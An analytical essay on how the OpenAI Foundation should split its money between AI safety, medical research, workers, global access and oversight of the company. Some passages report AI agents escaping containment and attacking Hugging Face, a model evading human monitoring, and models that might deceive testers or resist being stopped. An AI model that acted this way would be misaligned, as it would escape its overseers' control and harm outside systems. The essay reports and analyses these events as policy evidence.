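AI companies employ safety researchers and have good commercial reasons to do so, because customers want models that follow instructions. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment research. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors, so in principle it could make the company fund more safety work itself. If so, the Foundation's grants might do more good for other causes.

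One reply is that safety work inside a company lasts only as long as the company wants it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had greatly reduced the company's AGI safety staff. Vox put the loss in 2024 at about half. According to the open letter, OpenAI broke a promise to give its superalignment team 20% of its computing power. More recently, The Fletcher School reported that OpenAI had dropped its commitment to safety from its mission statement, though the company still discusses safety when it explains the mission.

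A better reply is that some safety work has no commercial buyer. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw can delay a product that the developer wants to sell. A governance researcher may propose rules that make every AI company's work slower and more expensive. Companies do pay outside testers, but they have little reason to pay for tests they would rather avoid or for research into how to restrict them. The Counterfactual adds that without legislation, companies can ignore advances in safety, so better alignment research inside the companies wouldn't be enough.

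OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. In February 2026 the company gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute set up, and said that no single organization could ensure AGI was safe. Governments and companies thus pay for some outside work, so it doesn't depend entirely on charities. Insurers could eventually pay for it too. Pathways AI proposes that the Foundation back insurance against AI disasters, and an insurer would presumably want an independent test of any system it covered.

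This reply supports the weak and middle versions more than the strong one. If companies will pay for much of the alignment research, the Foundation's money is most useful for independent testing and governance research. Those fields mainly need salaries, computing power and access to models, and it isn't obvious that they need close to $25 billion.

### Doesn't curing disease serve the mission too?

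The Foundation's mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, and a cure for Alzheimer's would be a very large benefit. Zaremba introduced the AI Resilience program by listing the Alzheimer's grants and the jobs program as earlier steps in the same mission. Mowshowitz is happy to see the health work done but thinks it doesn't advance the mission. The safety-first view is easier to defend if its supporters accept that health work serves the mission and argue that it doesn't depend on this funder, because governments, other foundations and drug companies will keep looking for cures whatever the Foundation does.

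That argument works well against grants for drugs that a company could later sell, but less well against several grants the Foundation has actually made. No company has much reason to publish the regulatory files of failed drug programs, as CTD Commons hopes to do, because its competitors would benefit as much as it would. The hepatitis C program doesn't depend on a new discovery, and its patients could be cured long before anyone builds AGI. If the lack of a commercial buyer is a good reason to fund independent AI testing, it is also a good reason to fund these projects. Anyone who would put safety ahead of them has to show that the next dollar does more good in safety work.

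## The case for dividing the money between health and protection from AI risks

The Foundation itself favors doing both. In his March 2026 note, Taylor gave the mission two "dimensions". One is to use AI on humanity's hardest problems, such as disease, so that people benefit from it. The other is to prepare society for the challenges that advanced AI brings. On this reading, an Alzheimer's grant is part of the mission and doesn't have to wait for safety work to finish.

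Taylor didn't say the two dimensions deserve equal money, or how the board should choose when they compete. Altman gave a hint the same month when he called new science, such as cures for diseases, "perhaps the most important way to increase quality of life long-term", according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*. He also said no company could deal with AI's threats alone, and that the world should move toward a "resilience-style approach" to safety. Zaremba's essay on resilience is the Foundation's fullest defense of that approach.

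### The argument from fire and electricity

Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem. He still calls that work central, but now sees it as "only one part of the puzzle". He bases this view on the history of general purpose technologies, the economists' term for inventions that reshape a whole society.

He starts with the harm these inventions did. Fire kept people warm but also burned down their cities. After Edison's Pearl Street Station lit up Manhattan in 1882, electricity caused fires and electrocutions, and some cities debated giving it up. People kept both and made them safer. They protected themselves from fire with hydrants, fire departments, building codes and materials that burn less easily. To make electricity safer, they used insulated wires and breakers, set up independent testers such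 as Underwriters Laboratories, and adopted the National Electrical Code. Public investment then brought electricity to places that private companies had not served.

Zaremba then applies this to AI, whose dangers he calls a mirror image of its benefits. A model that speeds up biological research could also help someone design a pathogen, even while following its user's instructions perfectly. Alignment alone wouldn't prevent that, so society also needs outside testers, common standards and better defenses. This is a good reason not to spend the whole safety budget on alignment.

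Some of the parallels already exist. The company has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their job is roughly that of Underwriters Laboratories. The company has also called for international technical standards for the most advanced AI, according to The Standard's *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research*. Those standards would be roughly equivalent to the electrical code.

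The history doesn't show that a charity should pay for any of this. Zaremba credits testing bodies, industry standards and public investment, and mentions no philanthropist. A supporter could reply that governments and standards bodies move slowly, and that a foundation can pay for the early work while they catch up.

That reply depends on speed, which Zaremba concedes is the one "critical difference" between AI and earlier technologies. Protection from fire took millennia to develop and protection from electricity took decades, but people have only years to develop protection from AI. He concludes that they must build the protections alongside the technology. But the difference may weaken the analogy more than he admits. Cities developed building codes partly by learning from fires, which works only if people survive the early disasters and have time to learn from them. Society can probably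 learn that way about chatbots that harm teenagers, but it may not get a second try after losing control of AI.

Unlike fires or faulty toasters, AI systems might resist being stopped and behave better when an inspector is watching. Zaremba doesn't discuss this as a problem for his analogy, though he writes that models could "break out" and deceive people. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company's Astra model can sometimes evade human monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). One of Apollo's tasks is to judge whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". No tester can do that well without better ways to find out what a model would do when nobody is checking, and developing them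 is a large part of alignment research. Independent testing therefore depends on progress in alignment, which has so far been limited. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said when he joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem".

Taylor's October 2025 comparison with cybersecurity fits better here, because hackers also adapt to defenses. But it is less reassuring, because cybersecurity keeps the internet usable despite constant break-ins, and that standard would be too low for an AI system that people couldn't switch off. Zaremba also picked technologies that societies managed to bring under control. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, since few people would call them safe even after decades of inspections and treaties.

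So the analogy supports spending on more than alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment is no more important than the other items. It also isn't a reason to fund medical research. The case for that half of the money depends on the health programs themselves.

### How the health programs should work

Trefethen chose Alzheimer's because medicine has made so little progress against it, while death rates from heart disease, infectious disease and some cancers have fallen over recent decades. Researchers have tested more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials since 2000, and almost all failed to work or had unwanted side effects. Trefethen attributes these failures to the disease's many interacting causes, which unfold over decades in an organ that is hard to study. AI can look for patterns across genes, symptoms and blood tests at once, so it might succeed where the search for a single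 cause did not.

To study disease pathways, scientists at the Arc Institute disturb lab-grown human tissue, for example by combining a genetic risk with an environmental one, and measure the effects. They use the results to train an AI model that helps them choose the next experiment. After many rounds, they hope to map the causes and find where several converge, because a drug that acts there could help more patients. The Institute for Protein Design can then design molecules to act at those points, but laboratories have to test them in cells, tissues and animals before anyone knows whether they work.

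Biomarkers are measurable signs of disease, such as proteins in the blood. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, will use AI to analyze them to improve diagnosis and streamline clinical trials (Local News Matters, 2026). Alzheimer's develops slowly, so a trial that waits for patients' memories to get worse takes years. A reliable blood marker could show much sooner whether a drug is having an effect. Researchers could also take the same measurements during trials for other diseases, as one recent heart disease trial did.

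The program also tests existing treatments against Alzheimer's. Trefethen's examples are lithium orotate, which restored memory in mice with a similar disease, and an off-patent shingles vaccine. The evidence for both is only suggestive. Good trials are expensive, and a company would have trouble earning back the cost because competitors could sell the same product. These trials are therefore probably the easiest part of the program to defend as charity. The drug design work is harder to defend, since the long list of failed trials suggests that lack of money hasn't been the main obstacle. It is worth funding if AI improves the odds. Trefethen calls the disease "a clear test" of what AI can do for health, and he expects some negative results.

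A third health program covers what the Foundation calls high-burden diseases. According to its job advertisement *Program Director, High-Burden Diseases*, a disease qualifies if it causes over 500,000 deaths a year or 25 million DALYs (disability-adjusted life years, meaning years of healthy life lost to illness or early death). A market failure must also leave research on the disease underfunded. Possible targets include tuberculosis, stroke, hepatitis B and deaths of newborns. The market requirement makes this program a better match for a charity than Alzheimer's research, since Alzheimer's affects many people in rich countries who would pay for a drug. But none of the Foundation's 2026 announcements includes a grant for this program.

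### Why firms don't pay for open data

Mahajan and Trefethen note that AI has started to produce new mathematics, partly because people can verify a proof without collecting new data, whereas biology usually needs new measurements. Their example of success is AlphaFold2, an AI system that learned to predict the shapes of proteins from the open Protein Data Bank and demonstrated its accuracy in a public competition. OpenADMET wants to repeat this for drug absorption. It will publish some of its measurements, withhold others, and test whose AI model best predicts the withheld ones. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, and difficulty predicting how they move through the body is a common reason.

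Drug companies would benefit from such data, but each has little reason to pay for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset costs $10 million to collect and would be worth $1 million to each of 30 companies. It would be worth $30 million in total, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $9 million. The companies could share the bill, but each would do better by letting the others pay. Economists call this a public goods problem. A company could also collect the data and keep it secret, which would leave other researchers no better off.

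The secrecy problem is extreme for the files of failed drugs, which contain safety results and correspondence with regulators that could save another company from repeating a mistake. Bankrupt biotech firms' files usually stay secret, as trade secrets, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*. Josh Morrison, who leads CTD Commons, thinks a copy would cost only tens of thousands of dollars. His organization has three sets of files, two of them from Lumen Bioscience, but sellers rejected its offers for two others this year. If owners are this reluctant, a large budget may not help much. Still, the files could be valuable. Ruxandra Teslo, the analyst who proposed the idea, says clinical trials take about 70% of the money and time spent developing a drug, so AI that only designs better molecules leaves most of the process as slow as before.

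Chicago Booth's *Partnering to Advance the Future of AI in Health* reports that most open medical datasets cover narrow US populations or special settings such as intensive care, and that researchers spend years on legal and logistical hurdles. Some institutions share data anyway, including a Stanford center that has collected more than a million annotated medical images that researchers can download free, according to Stanford HAI. Firms underfund open data because it is a public good, but the Foundation also needs to find the datasets that universities and governments won't pay for.

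### Reasons for a mixed portfolio

The Foundation has explained why it likes each program, but it hasn't published a general argument for dividing the money. Its supporters could offer several.

The usual first argument for dividing the money is that nobody knows whether AI will find a cure for Alzheimer's or whether alignment research will succeed. This uncertainty matters mainly because the Foundation can learn by making some grants in each field now, then shift money toward the ones that work. Without that chance to learn, uncertainty would be a weak reason to diversify. An investor diversifies because losing everything would be a personal disaster, but a charity that wants to do as much good as possible should accept a risky bet if the expected good is higher. Dividing the money is also a sensible compromise if the directors disagree about values, such as how to weigh a small chance of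 preventing human extinction against a better chance of curing a disease.

Falling returns, which count against giving safety nearly all the money, are a stronger reason to fund both. Suppose the good done in each field grows with the square root of spending, which means that four times the money does twice the good. Suppose also that AI resilience does twice as much good as health at the same level of spending. If $x$ and $y$ are the billions spent on resilience and health, the total is

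$$G = 2\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}.$$

This total is highest when the last dollar does equal good in both fields, which happens when $x = 4y$. For the $25 billion pledge, the results are:

| Resilience | Health | Total good (invented units) |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $0 | 10.0 |
| $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion | 10.6 |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | 11.2 |

Giving everything to resilience is the worst of the three options in this example, even though resilience does twice as much good as health at equal spending. An even split is better, but it isn't the best option either. The argument supports dividing the money but doesn't determine the proportions, and people who want most of it to go to safety can accept that. So far, 63% of the money announced for these two programs has gone to health. On the same curve, that share would be right if health did about 30% more good than resilience at equal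 spending. The Foundation hasn't said whether it believes health has an advantage like that.

How easy it is to give well also matters. In an online discussion of *$1 billion is not enough*, an essay urging the Foundation to spend far faster, one participant said giving is hard in AI safety because the field isn't well established, and in most academic research because funders know much less than the researchers do. The participant contrasted both with public health and global poverty. If that is right, it is a better argument for adding proven health services to the portfolio than for adding Alzheimer's research.

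Health and AI safety also overlap in biology. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines while trying to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. In this field, dividing the budget is better than funding only health or only safety, because a funder's health grants could add slightly to the risk by speeding up AI biology, which gives it a special reason to pay for defenses.

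The most political reason to fund health as well is that it could build public trust in AI. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*, reported doubts about whether new AI is fit for use in war, along with complaints about electricity costs and chatbots. If people see AI help to cure a disease, they may be less likely to reject the technology, as Zaremba says some cities nearly did with electricity. But trust does good only if AI deserves it. The Foundation also owns a large share of a company that would profit from public goodwill, so medical grants could end up working as advertising. Nor do such grants settle whether OpenAI's product serves humanity. Brian Mittendorf, an expert on nonprofit accounting, told Beaty that this question is as important as whether OpenAI's wealth goes to charity.

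### Could any rich foundation do this?

The main criticism of funding health is that any wealthy foundation could pay for medical research, a complaint Mowshowitz made about the current plans. In *Inside OpenAI’s controversial plan to abandon its nonprofit*, a former OpenAI employee more harshly criticized the earlier plan for a nonprofit devoted to health, education and science, calling its appeal to California's charities "pandering". The former employee said that most of the charity world doesn't care about AI safety, so a popular program could distract officials from OpenAI's original purpose.

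The best reply is that this foundation has AI expertise and models that others lack. Makanju says her team's role is to combine community groups' knowledge with the Foundation's own expertise, money and technical support. OpenAI also has GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that is better than its general models at reasoning about molecules, genes and disease, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. If the Foundation could give hundreds of laboratories early use of such tools, with engineers to help, it would be offering them more than money.

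However, researchers don't need the Foundation to get AI models. OpenAI, the company, gives approved biological defense teams free access to GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). The Gates Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, about 40% of it on health care, according to Observer's *Bill Gates Is Spending $1 Billion* (2026). It also has partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic's contribution includes credits for its Claude models and technical support. Meta is giving five US universities models, research funding and help from its researchers for work that includes dementia care and heart failure (Meta, 2026).

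The Foundation doesn't seem to make much use of its special access in its health grants either. The Arc Institute and the Institute for Protein Design describe building or using their own AI models, and a lithium trial depends more on patients than on a chatbot. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that many of the remaining breakthroughs need more data, which any rich funder can buy. The Foundation's staff may be better than most at judging which data would train a useful model, but that is a modest advantage.

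## The case for communities, workers and wider access to AI

People who favor communities, workers and wider access to AI emphasize the word "all" in OpenAI's mission to ensure that AI "benefits all of humanity". They care more about who benefits from the Foundation's money than about how much good it can do, which is what supporters of AI safety and of medical research mostly argue about.

Suppose AGI makes 100 million people richer by a total of $10 trillion a year, while a billion workers each lose $1,000 a year. The losses come to $1 trillion, so humanity as a whole is $9 trillion a year better off. AGI has then benefited humanity if only the total counts, but it has failed a billion people on a distributive reading of the mission, which looks at whether each person gains. *The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission Report* (2025), from the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit, warned that in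 practice "all" often ends up meaning "some". It also quoted OpenAI's Charter, the company's published principles, as saying AI's benefits should be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

Taken literally, the distributive reading is too demanding, because almost every new technology leaves someone worse off. A more workable version is that everyone should get a real share and that people with the least should come first. This version still allows for safety work, since an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. The two readings differ most over futures in which AI works as its developers intended but only some people benefit.

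### What the Nonprofit Commission recommended

OpenAI convened the commission in April 2025 and gave it about three months. Its five members included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, former head of a large California health foundation. They requested written input, held seven listening sessions and heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations. OpenAI also let them question its senior researchers. The participants included farmworkers' unions, food banks, arts groups and a few AI safety organizations, such as the Alignment Research Center.

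The report made ten recommendations:

1. Adopt a binding charter of mission and values.
2. Invest in line with the mission, and value the nonprofit's assets fairly.
3. Keep the board independent and accountable to the state attorneys general.
4. Fund education, health care, housing, local organizing and other everyday needs.
5. Quickly set up an emergency fund for civic groups that have lost support.
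6. Help people understand AI and influence how others use it.
7. Make long-term grants, and limit how long grantmaking staff can serve.
8. Combine steady funding for trusted groups with open calls for new ideas.
9. Keep money and staff ready for sudden events, such as a disinformation campaign.
10. Create permanent ways for communities to give feedback and disagree.

The commission also wanted the nonprofit to fund independent safety research and to pay labor groups, human rights groups and technology ethicists to look for dangerous flaws in AI systems. Its idea of safety was broad and included threats to people's dignity and to democracy. The commission proposed no dollar amounts and no split among causes.

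The advice wasn't binding. The OpenAI board thanked the commission and said it would keep listening, but it did not accept any particular recommendation in its reply. OpenAI did create the People-First AI Fund, which roughly matches the commission's fifth recommendation. The commission disbanded after delivering its report and has no role in overseeing the Foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

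### Should affected people help choose the causes?

The commission's main argument for letting people choose is that those who live with AI's effects know things a funder doesn't. A tenant may notice that screening software is turning people away long before a researcher measures it. Fairness is another reason, because people who bear a risk should have some say over it. The commission also quoted Manuel Pastor, who said that AI wouldn't exist without widely shared human knowledge. In his view, the public helped make AI and so deserves more than gifts from its owners.

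Consultation works best for harms that people have already felt. Nobody has yet lived through a loss of control over advanced AI, and future generations can't be consulted. People at a community meeting also can't establish which alignment method is likely to work. Even so, a representative group given the choice might well decide that spending to prevent catastrophe should come first.

The commission's choice of whom to ask is a bigger problem for its results. It said the organizations it heard from represent over 7 million Americans, and many of the groups it listed are in California. It acknowledged that AI affects the whole world and said it had started where its members' roots were deepest. Listening sessions in Lagos or Dhaka would probably have produced a different list. The commission also reported that some of the Californians were skeptical because they had seen consultation used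 for show before.

### What EyesOnOpenAI wants

EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of more than 60 California labor, philanthropic and civic groups. Most of its demands are about who controls the money, though people often group it with supporters of community grants. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* announced the coalition's April 2025 petition, which more than 50 organizations signed. They asked the attorney general to halt OpenAI's conversion until he had calculated the full value of its charitable assets, which they put at up to $300 billion, and then to make OpenAI transfer that value to independent nonprofits serving the public interest. The announcement didn't specify which causes the money should support.

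The coalition's model was how California treated health insurers that became for-profit in the 1990s. When Health Net converted, it set up the California Wellness Foundation with $300 million in cash and 80% of the new company's stock, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets*. A separate board ran that foundation. The OpenAI Foundation got 26% of the stock and kept control of the company. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the coalition wanted a proper accounting and an independent entity, and didn't oppose conversions in general.

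In May 2026 it made similar requests, asking the attorney general for an independent valuation before the company sells shares to the public and for a review of whether the Foundation's governance protects against conflicts of interest, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). It also planned to press the Foundation to diversify its assets in case AI share prices fall, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

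A board with no ties to the company could make very different grants, such as funding research that embarrasses the company or groups that want it regulated. But such a board could also spend everything on Alzheimer's research, so the coalition's demands support community spending only indirectly. Many of the petition's signers were also the kind of nonprofit that might have received the money, so they had an interest in the outcome.

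### Helping workers before they lose their jobs

The argument for workers, like the argument for safety, depends on timing. When the Foundation announced its jobs program in May 2026, it said that "the window to get this right is shorter than we're used to", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers* (2026). Governments can take years to change unemployment insurance, taxes and training, and someone who has just lost a job can't wait that long. The program's labor market research will therefore include forecasts of AI's economic effects as well as measurements of them.

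Measurement is probably the easiest part to justify, because officials who can't tell whether AI or an ordinary recession is causing layoffs will struggle to choose a remedy. Testing remedies early would also help them choose. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reported that the Foundation is an anchor partner of RAISE US, a new nonprofit with more than $500 million for education and training. Its founders, former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, are starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, where they want to connect schools more closely with employers. They are also looking at corporate tax changes that would encourage companies to keep people in work.

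It isn't clear how many people will need this help. The day before the Foundation's announcement, Altman said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a paper from the think tank Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That argument is convincing for cheap measures that would be useful anyway, such as better data or training that works in any downturn, but less so for an expensive program designed around one forecast.

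The Foundation also can't support displaced workers by itself. If a million people lost their jobs to AI, $250 million would come to $250 each. The Foundation can do much more by using the money to help design and test programs that governments then pay for.

### Paying people directly

Some proposals would give people a share of AI's profits. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026 that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many firms and pay the returns to people, including those who own no investments. The Nonprofit Commission had earlier proposed a smaller program, an AI dividend in a tribal or rural region where automation had displaced workers.

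Direct payments are the most literal way to benefit all of humanity, but the Foundation's wealth is small next to the number of people in the world. Dividing the $167 billion in its tax filing among 8.2 billion people would give each about $20, once. If the Foundation kept the assets and paid out 4% a year, each person would get

$$\frac{0.04 \times \$167\ \text{billion}}{8.2\ \text{billion people}} \approx \$0.81 \text{ a year.}$$

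At the company's November 2026 valuation, the payment would still be less than $1.50. Paying everyone a meaningful dividend would require owning far more of the economy than one charity does.

US charity law is another obstacle. Mittendorf told the Associated Press that a limited-liability company, the form Anthropic chose for its benefit fund, can make payouts to individuals that a charity can't. Charities can give money to people in need, so the restriction matters most for a dividend that goes to rich and poor alike. The Foundation could still pay for a trial among poor households, or for research on how a public fund should work. OpenAI, the company, already funds some of that research. Its 14 policy projects include work on how workers, businesses and regions can share productivity gains, with results due in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University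 for advanced AI research* (2026).

Nobody has settled who would choose the recipients. A fund that pays only Americans would leave out about 96% of humanity.

### AI for people outside the United States

The case for global access is that AI could help poor countries most, but people there often can't use it. One reason is that developers trained many AI tools on text from the internet, which contains little material in many African and Asian languages. If a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her water has broken, a model might translate this as "thrown away water", according to the Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. A nurse who relied on that translation could miss the start of labor.

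Better data is the remedy. Google, which belongs to the voice and language coalition that the Foundation joined, is paying for more than 150,000 hours of recorded speech from every district in India so that models can learn dialects as well as major languages. The coalition will track its members' promises and try to fill gaps, although it had not settled its governance when it launched. Mark Suzman, who runs the Gates Foundation, said the work would be worth doing even if AI stopped improving today. Someone who wants companies to slow down the most advanced AI could therefore support this work without contradiction.

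Farm forecasting also makes existing technology available to more people. Traditional weather models need supercomputers that many poorer countries can't afford. AI models learn from past atmospheric data and can match or beat traditional forecasts with much less computing power, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Researchers can combine several models and adjust them to predict what farmers need to know, such as when the rains will be steady enough for planting. A farmer who plants after a false start to the monsoon can lose the crop in the dry spell that follows. Farmers get the forecast by text, voice message or chatbot and can report whether it was right.

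The Foundation cites several randomized trials in which farmers who received timely forecasts changed what they planted or spent. It calls this evidence "promising" and says better decisions can raise incomes. The $60 million program would cost the Foundation 60 cents for each of the 100 million farmers it hopes to reach, though governments will also pay some of the costs. If one farmer in 20 acted on a forecast, those farmers would have to gain an average of at least $12 each to cover the grant. That seems achievable, but farmers may not trust the forecasts they receive on their phones. The grantees plan to test whether farmers understand and use the messages.

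Gates makes a similar argument about health care. When the Gates Foundation and OpenAI launched a $50 million program for 1,000 African clinics, he said AI would matter even more in delivering care than in discovering drugs, according to Observer's *Bill Gates and OpenAI Join Forces to Launch A.I. Health Program* (2026). The program starts in Rwanda, which has one health worker per 1,000 people. AI will help staff register patients, decide who needs care first and make referrals.

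By comparison, the Foundation's community grants look narrow, because all 163 recipients in the 2026 People-First round are American. Yesil Science's health-technology blog post *Why OpenAI Is Funding Local Nonprofits* (2026) complained that such local giving leaves global health crises "in the dark". The largest 2026 program aimed entirely at people in poorer countries, farm forecasting, accounts for only about 7% of the money announced.

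The OpenAI Foundation defends the US grants by saying that people turn first to local nonprofits when they need help with housing or disability benefits. The money is unrestricted, so each group can choose any AI tool, or none. The Foundation's example is the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina, which used AI for office work and helped its partner schools triple the number of students receiving mental health services. This result suggests that small grants can pay for useful work, but it isn't a reason for a charity with a global mission to make these grants only in the United States, where similar groups already have many other possible funders.

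### Do small grants mainly buy goodwill?

Someone who wants the Foundation to put safety first could accept all these aims and still object that hundreds of gifts of a few hundred thousand dollars each make it popular in many places but have little effect on how AGI turns out. So far, mostly nonprofit leaders have made this complaint publicly. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a member of EyesOnOpenAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", however much it spends.

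The timing gives critics some support. *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (Goldman, 2025) notes that OpenAI wanted the commission's advice well before the end of 2025, when it also hoped to finish its restructuring. Vox reported that most of the fund's first grantees had little connection to AI and that several belonged to EyesOnOpenAI. One of them, the organizing network PICO California, received $450,000, more than twice the average. Its director said the grant put no unusual limits on advocacy and that PICO would stay in the coalition. OpenAI also subpoenaed some coalition members during its lawsuit with Musk, which was unlikely to win their support. The grants may have softened other critics, but PICO's case suggests they didn't silence the groups that received them.

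The best reply is that public legitimacy is part of the mission. Daniel Zingale, who convened the commission, said AI was too important to leave to business or government alone, according to Newsday. He wanted a "common sector" in which ordinary people take part in decisions. Work on fair distribution could also help with safety. Raimondo fears that mass unemployment could destabilize American democracy, and an unstable government would be worse at regulating dangerous AI.

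This reply is a better defense of the aims than of the People-First grants. An unrestricted grant lets a food bank decide how to use the money, but gives the people it feeds no say in how the Foundation spends its next billion. They would get a say only through the permanent feedback channels the commission recommended. Language data and farm forecasts would also better serve the goal of a fair share for everyone, because they reach far more people per dollar, many of them much poorer than the average American.

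## The case that governing OpenAI matters more than safety grants

The arguments about alignment research, disease and jobs are about how the Foundation should spend its money. But the Foundation also controls one of the companies most likely to build AGI, and some people think that control is its main way to make AI safer. A grant can pay a researcher to find a safer way to train a model, but the people who control the company can make it use that method, or hold the model back until it does.

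Staff of Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology take this view in a September report (Not For Private Gain, 2026). They call oversight of the company the nonprofit's "most important, most at-risk, and least visible function". They also describe philanthropy as the other half of its job, so they aren't arguing against grants.

In a story that WTOP carried, nonprofit accounting expert Brian Mittendorf warned that tax forms don't capture OpenAI's activities well or show how far those activities serve its mission. The forms list grants and assets, but readers can't learn from them whether ChatGPT is good for its users or whether the company tests its models carefully enough.

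Mittendorf called the question of whether the product serves humanity "equally important", which is weaker than saying control matters more than grants. The stronger claim also depends on the Foundation being able and willing to change what the company does.

### What the Foundation controls

On paper the Foundation's powers are very strong. OpenAI agreed to them in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which it signed the day before it completed the recapitalization:

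- The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, issue new stock that can vote for directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' profits against it.
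- The Safety and Security Committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

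Delaware secured nearly the same commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that it is unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company this way. He said the safety committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

The Foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of shares, called Class N. That control doesn't depend on its 26% stake, so it could sell ordinary shares to pay for grants without giving up control. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares, and it must tell California's attorney general 21 days before agreeing to any material weakening of their rights. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that these rights, and the committee's, will survive a stock market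 listing.

The committee's powers are clearer for releases than for training and internal testing, where a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The committee's remit includes "model development", so its approval right may cover those stages too. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract that creates the right, or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. If the most dangerous systems are those a company uses internally to speed up its own research, a committee that controls only releases would act too late.

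### How the Foundation has used its control

The best evidence that the committee has an effect is testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said no one had pushed back. A grant to an outside researcher couldn't have delayed those models, though the public doesn't know which models they were or whether the extra time made them safer.

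The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is less encouraging. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realize its own models had carried out the attack.

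OpenAI made each of these decisions internally, and a well-informed committee might have stopped the tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the early warnings. By 11 September Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Ukrainian site Internetua. The episode is good evidence that decisions at OpenAI matter for safety, but much weaker evidence that the Foundation is influencing them.

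The committee may lack the time to oversee the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them with oversight, although it has hired several people to run its grant programs. The memorandum gives the Foundation's board the final say on what support the company must provide, so if the committee has no staff, the board could fix that without anyone's permission.

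Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation differently at the trial. Asked whether it had staff for AI safety research, he said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research, so he may not have meant to deny the Foundation's oversight role. Still, anyone who thinks the Foundation can do most for safety through its control of the company would want its chair to mention that control.

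The overlap between the two boards is another reason for doubt. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports the July 2026 appointments of David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Each joined both boards and runs a company that OpenAI features on its website as a customer. After their appointments, nine people served on both boards and only Kolter served on the Foundation's alone. When these nine directors consider halting a model, they are supposed to ignore what it would cost the company they also direct. Their dual role could affect grants too, since a board that is reluctant to restrain the company may also prefer funding Alzheimer's research to funding people who want to restrain it.

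OpenAI's history gives another reason not to equate legal power with practical power. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. He left in 2021, citing a conflict of interest because his wife had helped found Anthropic. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal right to fire Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and the board couldn't keep the company running without them, so it took him back within days.

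### Paul Christiano joins the board

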